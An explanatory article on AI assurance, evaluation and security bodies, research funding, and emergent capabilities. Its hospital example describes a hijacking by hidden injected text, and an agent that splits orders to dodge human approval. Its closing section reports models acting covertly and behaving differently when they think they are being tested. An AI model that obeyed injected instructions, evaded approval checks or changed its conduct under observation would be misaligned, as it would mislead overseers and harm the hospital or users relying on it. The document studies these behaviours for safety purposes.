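# Public-private bodies for AI assurance, security and the evaluation of autonomous agents

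## What assurance, evaluation and security mean for AI agents

Public-private bodies for AI assurance and security are organisations through which governments, AI companies and universities study how advanced AI systems behave, protect those systems from theft and tampering, and test AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Some are government institutes whose staff test commercial models. Others are research consortia, private firms that check AI systems under public rules, or fellowships that pay researchers to work on public problems for a fixed term. The oldest government institute dates from November 2023, but much of the vocabulary is older. The term "assurance", for example, comes from accountancy, and people who apply it to AI define it in different ways.

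### Assurance, evaluation, audit and standards

AI assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in an AI system for a stated use, and communicating that evidence to those who rely on the system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring (collecting data on how the system performs, along with documents about its design), evaluating (weighing the risks, for instance against benchmarks in a standard) and communicating (which can mean a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate). If a developer tests a model carefully but keeps the results private, nobody outside the company has any more reason to trust the model than before. The evidence also has to match the use, since evidence that a model summarises contracts well gives a buyer little reason to let it pay invoices.

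An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers need different experiments for capabilities, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and tendencies, such as asking permission before spending money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, also uses the word for the analysis of organisations. It distinguishes evaluation from verification, which it defines as confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

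The same authors define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor may run tests, but may also read board minutes and interview staff. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) separates audit from assurance more sharply, using a distinction from business accounting. In accounting, an audit checks a firm's statements against what the firm did, while assurance also examines how the firm produces its records. Applied to AI, an audit examines outcomes for faults, mostly after deployment. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement, and it includes the audit.

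Researchers do not yet use "audit" and "assurance" consistently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that others use "audit" for what they themselves call "assurance". The audits that Brundage and colleagues want, which include staff interviews and continuous monitoring, would count as assurance in Kim and colleagues' terms. Someone who hears that a system passed an audit therefore still has to find out what the auditor examined.

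A standard is an agreed way of doing something, usually set out in a document negotiated by the members of an international standards body. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In its example, a check for bias relies on separate standards for what "bias" means, how to measure it, who in the organisation is responsible for the result, and how much bias is acceptable. Without the last of these, two auditors could report the same figure and disagree about whether the system passes. The UK government acknowledges in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that technical standards for AI systems and for AI assurance are still developing, which leaves it unclear what requirements an assessor should check a system against.

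### Agents and their security

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which plans and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the evaluation institute inside the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. CAISI limited its questions to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and left out chatbots and programs that only look up documents.

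*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 prominent agents. To be included, a product had to work autonomously, break a high-level goal into steps, act directly on the world, and be general enough to handle vague instructions. In practice, this meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance and had write access to a computer.

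An AI agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does so through a user who reads its output and acts on it, and who therefore has a chance to notice the mistake. An agent also reads a good deal of material that its owner did not write, which exposes it to agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, and the agent follows them. According to CAISI, a hijacked agent can leak the user's private data or download and run malicious code.

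Agents are also harder to test than chatbots. A chatbot's behaviour comes mostly from its model, but an agent's also depends on its scaffolding, tools and permissions, and several companies may each control a part. In most of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, the developer used another company's model. The seller cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use such an agent, and customers cannot inspect the model. This makes it easy to commit what Brundage and colleagues call the "abstraction error", which is testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

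AI security is the protection of AI systems, and of the hardware and networks they run on, against theft, tampering and misuse. This includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish security from safety, which they use to mean that a system functions without causing significant harm, whether by accident or through malicious use. A model can therefore be secure but unsafe, for example if it is well protected against theft but gives a patient dangerous advice.

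### A hospital's purchasing agent

An example shows how much assurance, evaluation and security can differ. Suppose a hospital buys an agent to keep its wards stocked. The agent reads the inventory database and suppliers' emails, compares prices, and places orders below a set value without asking anyone. The vendor built the agent on another company's model, and the hospital's technicians gave it access to the accounts.

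Before switching the agent on, the hospital replays a year of past orders, and the agent nearly always picks the right product in the right quantity. Once the agent is in use, a supplier sends it a message with instructions hidden in white text on a white background. They tell the agent to send over the competitors' quotes and place the next glove order through a new account. The agent complies because it has no reliable way to tell the hospital's instructions from a stranger's when both reach it as text. The evaluation correctly showed that the agent buys well when all its correspondents are honest, but security failed. The hospital was also mistaken if it took the score as assurance for live use, because the test contained no hostile supplier.

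Ordinary computer security would help here, up to a point. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires, the technicians would not have let the agent change payment details. But they cannot stop it from reading suppliers' emails, because that is its job. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among those who answered CAISI's request, who widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

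Suppose that nobody attacks the agent, or that every attack fails. The managers have told it to lower the cost per item, so it buys sutures in lots so large that half will expire on the shelf. It also splits big orders into smaller ones, each just under the value at which a human would have to approve. Every instruction it received was genuine, and the agent is secure in the narrow sense. Assurance still fails, because proving that no outsider can tamper with the agent does not prove that it buys what the wards need. Assurance also requires an evaluation of what the agent tends to do when a target conflicts with the purpose behind it.

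Some would still class part of this as security. CAISI's list of security risks covers hostile data and planted backdoors, but also uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. One example it gives is "specification gaming", in which a model meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. Splitting orders to avoid an approval check plausibly belongs in this category, while overbuying sutures probably does not, although the hospital loses money either way. A body with a mandate for "security" alone could therefore reasonably take on the first problem and ignore the second.

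Finally, suppose an auditor asks an agent's vendor for documents. The vendor produces a risk policy, a data-protection certificate and a signed statement naming the responsible manager, and the auditor correctly reports that they are in order. But nobody has ever tested the agent on a difficult case. Evaluation is missing, so any assurance based on the audit contains no evidence about how the agent behaves.

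This last situation looks common, at least from the outside. Of the 30 agents surveyed by Staufer and colleagues, only five had no compliance standard on record, but 25 had no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. HubSpot, for example, lists data security and privacy certifications for its Breeze agents and had an outside firm try to break in, but it published neither the method nor the results. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some firms may run tests that they don't publish. A hospital deciding whether to buy an agent could not tell whether it had been tested privately or not at all.

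### Who pays, who governs, who supplies the models

Four kinds of organisation try to fill these gaps. A research consortium pools money, models, computing power and staff from government, companies and universities for agreed research. A government evaluation institute develops test methods and uses them on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A private assessor, independent of both developer and user, checks a system or a developer's practices. The assessors of interest here follow rules that a public authority sets. A fellowship pays researchers for a limited term to work on public research or inside a public agency.

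A body is public-private when some of its funding, governance, staff and models come from government and some from private organisations. CAISI is a government office with government staff, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers for early access to the models it tests. Companies often pay the private assessors that examine them, so Brundage and colleagues want other ways of funding audits explored urgently.

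Public and private organisations can also share governance, as they do in the AI Assurance Consortium, which the UK government convened. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the work on building an AI assurance profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on measurement. techUK, a trade association, leads the industry advisory group.

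The most explicit bargain is still a proposal. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a consortium led jointly by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, they would get government-funded researchers working on their deployment problems, early access to results and a share of the intellectual property. A companion fellowship would train researchers and recruit some of them to run small, fast grants. Kraprayoon wants the government involved because he expects companies to underinvest in research with no quick commercial return.

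### Origins

In November 2023 the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where attending countries signed a declaration recommending measures that included safety testing and evaluation of the most capable models. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, which it describes as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. It became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI below) in February 2025. The United States founded an institute within NIST, also in November 2023, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A consortium for outside organisations followed in 2024 and grew to about 280 members, as FedScoop reports in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

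The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it CAISI. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, the same season that an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". TechRadar covers the order in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

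Many proposals for joint bodies date from around the same time in 2025. On April 29, NITRD, the coordinating office for federal computing research, asked the public on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) how to rewrite the previous administration's national plan for AI research. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked what the government should fund over the next three to five years, especially where industry was unlikely to invest, and invited ideas for new kinds of research partnership with companies and universities. Its examples of possible priorities included "AI standards, security and reliability" and advances in agentic AI, but did not name safety or evaluation.

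The request closed on May 29, and NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* collects 333 responses. In a memo published on June 10, Kraprayoon urged OSTP and NSF to include three research problems in the new plan: understanding emergent behaviour (capabilities and tendencies that developers neither designed nor predicted), securing the hardware and infrastructure that AI runs on, and preparing for a world with many agents.

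## The argument for a joint public and private body

Kraprayoon argues for a consortium in four steps. First, AI systems are too unreliable and insecure for some of their intended uses. Second, companies will not pay for all the research that would fix this. Third, the government cannot do that research alone, because companies and universities hold the models, much of the computing power and most of the expertise. Fourth, a body that brings them together will achieve more than separate grants would. Someone who accepts only the first three steps would spend more on research without creating a consortium.

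### Whether unreliability holds back use

Attackers can manipulate frontier models into actions their owners never intended. The models also produce convincing falsehoods, and researchers struggle to predict some of their behaviour. Kraprayoon expects these flaws to matter more as people use AI for medical diagnosis, financial decisions and military systems. He also cites polling in which only 32% of Americans trust AI, and argues that low trust will slow adoption. The poll only weakly supports this, since people may distrust AI for reasons that reliability research would not address, such as fear for their jobs.

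The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, answered the same White House consultation and objected to the emphasis on preventing harm. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* argues that the previous national research plan assumed benefits would follow once the risks were under control. A safer system can still be unusable, or never reach the people who need it. ITIF therefore wants a plan that aims to enable success as well as avoid failure.

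ITIF's example is Pingoo AI, a tool that the Veterans Health Administration is piloting to give diabetic veterans up-to-date health information. Suppose the agency prioritizes reliability. Researchers have published many ways to improve it, including better document retrieval, filters for false statements and warnings when the model is uncertain. But they have published little on which of these matters most in a system like Pingoo, so the agency has to guess. ITIF wants the government to fund research that links such design choices to results, along with research on producing better data.

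Much of this fits inside Kraprayoon's programme, because measuring how far a design choice improves reliability is a form of evaluation. His argument also holds if unreliability is only one obstacle among several. But the two proposals compete for money. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10% of their existing AI research funds into assurance and security, which might leave less for the research on data that ITIF wants. It is also unsettled how much assurance research speeds up adoption. *AI Forge*, DARPA's web page for a research programme it developed with NSF, presents it as a hypothesis that such research can speed up adoption.

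### Why companies might not pay

Kraprayoon accepts that companies fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. He expects gaps in his three research areas, each for a different reason. Work on emergent behaviour is expensive and earns little in the short run. Protecting infrastructure against hostile states takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate without a clear sign of demand. When agents belonging to several companies cause damage together, it may be unclear who is liable, so each company has less reason to prevent it.

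To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that a method for tracing which agent set off a chain of faulty transactions would cost $20 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to each of eight companies. The project would be well worth doing, because the total benefit would be $48 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $14 million. If all eight split the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million and have a net gain of $3.5 million.

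A company that expects the other seven to go ahead does better by staying out. The seven would pay about $2.9 million each and still profit, while the eighth would get the method for free and gain the full $6 million. Every company can think this way, and as few as four could fund the project without losing money, so each has reason to hope that it won't be needed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this free-riding and notes that it causes underinvestment even when everyone recognises the shared benefit.

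| Arrangement | Gain to each company that pays | Gain to each company that does not |
|---|---|---|
| One company pays | –$14 million | $6 million |
| Four pay, results open to all | $1 million | $6 million |
| Seven pay, results open to all | about $3.1 million | $6 million |
| All eight pay | $3.5 million | no such company |
| Seven pay, results for members only | about $3.1 million | nothing |
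| Government pays, results open to all | no such company | $6 million |

The companies could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all eight do. A company that refused would get nothing. But the threat is hard to believe, because the other seven would still profit by going ahead without it.

If the government pays the $20 million and publishes the method, no company has to wait for another to pay, and all eight each gain $6 million. But taxpayers will have given them something they could have afforded themselves. A half subsidy costs taxpayers less, but each company would still be tempted to let the others pay. If all eight split the remainder, each pays $1.25 million and gains $4.75 million, while a company that stays out still gains $6 million. A single company would profit from paying the remainder alone only if the subsidy exceeded $14 million, and even then it would prefer that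 another company paid.

Keeping the results for members is a cheaper way to remove the temptation to stay out, because a company outside the group gets nothing. This is practical for software but much harder for a scientific finding that anyone can use after hearing it. It also shuts out hospitals and small firms that could have used the method at no extra cost. Kraprayoon's consortium would offer companies a milder form of this, early access, which works only if the head start is worth more than the fee. If the results are worth $6 million to a company immediately and $4 million later, the head start is worth $2 million, so the company does better to wait than to pay a $2.5 million fee.

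The case for public funding is clearest when most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry, because restricting results to members does not help then. Suppose the project is worth only $2 million to each company but would spare the public $40 million in harm. Its total value rises to $56 million, but the companies' combined benefit is $16 million, less than the cost, so they would turn it down even if none of them tried to free-ride. The government would have to add more than $4 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives AI-generated intimate imagery as a real example of harm to outsiders, since the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not.

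The example also assumes that everybody knows in advance what the research will be worth. Nobody does, and a government that pays for a project still has to choose the right one.

### What companies already fund

The obvious objection to a joint body is that companies already do a great deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the universities. Companies can also organise themselves without a government. In July 2026 more than 30 of them formed the Open Secure AI Alliance. *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as an effort to build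 industry support for continued access to open-source models. *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* (Dent, 2026) reports that its other stated aim is better cybersecurity.

Supporters reply that companies choose topics that suit them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% concerned better use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None concerned the safety of many agents interacting, and the researchers did not expect companies' incentive to study it to grow much. The count is now two years old and leaves out research the companies kept private. There could be a lot of it, because publishing a security technique can help attackers defeat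 it.

Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' safety papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or persuasion. They blame commercial incentives, but the share was only 6% at the universities, so the profit motive cannot be the whole explanation. They also point out that outsiders lack the usage logs and incident reports needed for this work. If access is the main obstacle, grants without data would do little to increase research on these issues.

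Direct evidence that companies spend too little on safety is limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other fields. A more recent mathematical model, in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), gives mixed results. It considers one model provider that serves several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full value of its safety work. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are among those that most concern Kraprayoon, and assumes in the main version that accidents do not directly harm the provider's finances or reputation.

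Kraprayoon's claim is therefore strongest for particular topics, above all interactions between agents and harms to outsiders. It does not mean that companies neglect safety research in general. The US government has accepted a version of the claim. When DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, DARPA said that many of the AI problems most important to national security remained underexplored because they had no immediate commercial application.

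### What the government lacks

Kraprayoon writes that much of the technical expertise now sits in universities, start-ups and AI companies, and that government laboratories have fallen behind. The government also depends on companies for access to the models. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Without the developers' cooperation, government testers would have access only to the versions available to any customer.

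Computing power is also scarce. In 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs for science, to which states, universities, philanthropies and companies would contribute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in NSF's announcement that pooling would reach a scale "no federal program, could achieve alone".

A sceptic could answer that CAISI's 40 evaluations show no new consortium is needed, because a government office obtained the models through separate agreements with each company. The government could also rent computing power and pay higher salaries.

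This answer works for testing and less well for research. The agreements let government evaluators examine particular models, but they don't give a university group studying how abilities emerge the means to run many experiments on models of different sizes. According to DARPA, AI Forge is meant to give university researchers access to frontier-scale computing power and models. Hiring has not solved the problem either. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that a White House AI task force was short of expertise and struggling with partnerships in October 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has experts of its own, had no visible part in the project, so some of the government's shortage comes from not using the people it already employs.

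### A joint body or separate grants

Kraprayoon expects a consortium to share resources quickly, run collaborative projects and put results into practice sooner, but he doesn't compare it with spending the same money on grants. The evidence he gives favours grants. He calls an earlier NSF programme of small, fast grants "wildly effective" because more than 10% of its projects led to transformative results. He wants such grants as well as the consortium, so this evidence doesn't contradict him, but he gives none for the consortium itself.

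A single agency can also fund assurance research. In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check a system's conclusions by logical proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). A university team can do such work without access to a company's secrets, and a consortium would mostly add coordination work.

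The case for a joint body is stronger when a project needs things that different organisations own. A grant can pay a researcher to design a defence for a data centre, but it cannot make a company let her try it on one. It also cannot make rival companies connect their agents in a shared test. Kraprayoon's argument would be stronger if it covered only such projects.

Another objection is that the United States already has a joint body. NIST's consortium now has six task groups, which draft standards, documentation templates and evaluation methods. One deals with chemical and biological security, but none is devoted to protecting model weights or to interactions between agents, so the overlap with Kraprayoon's plan is partial. However, the consortium's history suggests that a joint body may not keep working on long-term problems. When NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name, it also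 shifted the group's focus to measurement, innovation and adoption.

AI Forge comes closest to what Kraprayoon proposed. A nonprofit will run a forum of companies, universities and government representatives, which will choose, fund and manage university-led research, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. NSF also hopes staff and ideas will move more freely between the three groups. The programme is too new to show whether this works better than grants.

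### The expert survey

Kraprayoon writes that recent research found "substantial expert consensus" on priorities that match his three problems. He is one of eight authors of the main survey behind this view, which comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation where he worked. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, which recommended similar priorities, also cites the survey. The survey, the memo and the response should therefore not count as three independent sources.

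In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mainly people who had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. About half of those who described themselves were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits, and only one gave government as their main affiliation.

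Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated each area on two five-point scales. For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages, so the maximum score was 25. The table gives the five highest-scoring areas and four others that are relevant to Kraprayoon's plan, with the number of ratings in brackets.

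| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and how specific abilities grow with scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
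| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Security of model weights and keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Emergent behaviour and agents rank highly. Infrastructure security scores high on importance but low on tractability, partly because respondents had to assume a limit of $10 million and two years. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it needs larger and longer programmes. That supports a permanent body more strongly than the top-ranked areas do. However, data-centre security was among the areas on which respondents disagreed most.

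The order at the top could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of emergence research, and all gave it the maximum. If one of them had given it a four, its score would have been about 19.8 and it would have come third. The ranking also covers only 76 areas, because the researchers dropped 29 that had too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Those areas are missing because of who answered, so the ranking can't be used to judge how much they matter.

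The experts surveyed had an interest in the result because they were rating their own fields, and the researchers could not check for bias because the survey was anonymous. They describe the findings as directional. The rating questions also did not cover whether companies would do the work anyway or whether a consortium would do it better, so the scores can help in choosing topics but not in choosing an institution. Some of the written comments also weaken the case for government leadership. Respondents who discussed the monitoring of agents wanted funding to favour arrangements outside direct government control, because such monitoring overlaps with surveillance.

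### Regulation and capture

Some critics would rather compel companies than cooperate with them. Companies have adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. A binding rule changes companies' incentives directly. In the example where the public stood to lose $40 million, if a law made the eight companies equally liable for that harm, the project would be worth $7 million to each. They would then want to pay for it as a group, but none would pay alone, and each would still prefer to wait for the others. Liability and a joint project can therefore work together, because liability makes companies count the harm to outsiders and a joint project spreads the cost.

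*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) offers one way to combine public and private efforts. A law requiring AI companies to carry insurance through a shared insurer would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Regulation has its own drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, minimum safety levels raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Regulators also need a way to check compliance, and they cannot enforce a rule that agents must interact safely until researchers work out how to measure safe interaction. Rules can be withdrawn too, as when President Trump rescinded a 2023 executive order that required companies to share safety details of powerful models with the US government.

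Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, told the same consultation that it supported joint initiatives, including the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. It also asked for voluntary, "industry-driven" standards, and argued that partnership with industry would help the standards reflect every stakeholder's views and a practical understanding of how to apply them. That may well be true, but businesses would also be helping to write the standards that others use to judge them.

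The worry is regulatory capture, which *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) defines as undue influence by an industry over the agencies or lawmakers meant to regulate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it more likely: rapid innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Capture can happen without bribery. *Both eyes open* (2023) points out that regulators and companies often recruit from the same small group of qualified people, who may come to share a view of the risks that suits the industry.

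*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that a research institute can work closely with companies if other agencies keep the power to regulate. This separation protects the regulator's formal decisions from company influence, but companies could still influence which research the institute does, and the regulator will later depend on that research.

The two invented projects show how that choice could go wrong even if everyone acted honestly. Each costs $20 million. The first is worth $48 million, all of it to the companies, and the second is worth $56 million, of which the companies receive only $16 million. A consortium that let its corporate members choose would pick the first, although the second is worth more in total. Kraprayoon's offer to companies, government-funded researchers working on their deployment problems, also favors projects that benefit the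 companies. Giving public members the final say would correct the vote, provided they did not have to rely on the companies to tell them what each project was worth.

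## Emergent behaviour as a task for public research

The first research problem in Kraprayoon's plan is emergent behaviour. He wants a scientific account of how AI systems learn and reason, developed mainly through evaluations. A public body with this task would test models for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. It would also study the tests themselves to find out what their scores mean. As examples he cites Wijk and colleagues (2024), who compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research problems, and McKenzie and colleagues (2023), who collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

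He also writes that as AI systems grow, they develop capabilities that researchers cannot predict. Researchers have debated since 2022 how far this is true.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, researchers cannot predict them in future models by testing today's.

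Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement was smooth.

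A simple example reproduces the effect. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct, out of 20 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
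| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

When per-step accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model gets an average of three more steps right out of 20, but its rate of completing all 20 rises from about 1% to 36%. Small tests exaggerate the jump. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.70 would score zero about 92% of the time and appear to have no ability.

Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual progress. They doubted that this was the full explanation, because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice questions are usually scored all-or-nothing too.

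### What stays hard to predict

Forecasting is not easy even with the formula. If a forecaster expects the next model to reach an accuracy of 0.95 per step and is right to within 0.02, the success rate on the whole task could still be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The formula also stops holding when a model checks its own work. If a model with an accuracy of 0.80 starts to fix half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 0.90, and its success rate rises from 1% to 12% although it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

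A safety tester often cannot switch to partial credit either, because an intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps of a break-in has not broken in. The harm therefore follows the right-hand column of the table. Partial credit is still useful as an early warning, but only for tasks that somebody thought to test. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), still describes new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

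In 2026, UK AISI wrongly predicted that no model released that year would break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building to test hacking ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt and in all 12 of its runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists as a caveat that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This may partly explain the unexpected result.

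### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the fullest public record of such testing by a government. It covers more than 30 models tested over two years, the newest dating from October 2025. Before the report, AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had listed no second edition by late November 2026.

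AISI used automatically marked question sets, longer written tasks such as laboratory protocols, and tasks in simulated computer environments. It usually ran each task ten times per model and tracked the best result so far.

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
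| Simplified steps toward self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts (2025) |
| Advice on failed laboratory experiments | below experts (until mid-2024) | almost 90% above experts (2025) |

The comparisons with experts are relative. The biologists answered 38% of the questions correctly, so a 60% lead means a score of about 61%.

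AISI also studied whether models help people without training. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. If a fifth of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the model group would have. AISI checked some protocols in a laboratory.

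Models still failed at long tasks with many steps. They could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. They did well at the early steps of self-replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, but badly at later ones, such as keeping a copy running.

Outsiders can't check much of this. AISI names no models or companies and withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. Other AI models mark many of the written answers, and experts estimated how long the cyber tasks would take instead of timing people on them.

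The findings also soon became outdated. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months or faster. In a 2026 post, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. The 2025 report found that models struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but by April 2026 one model had completed an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

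### Models that recognise a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against covert action before acting. They counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, in more than 180 test environments. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

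However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. By February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report also covered this problem. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) states that some models can distinguish testing from deployment and change their behaviour to match.

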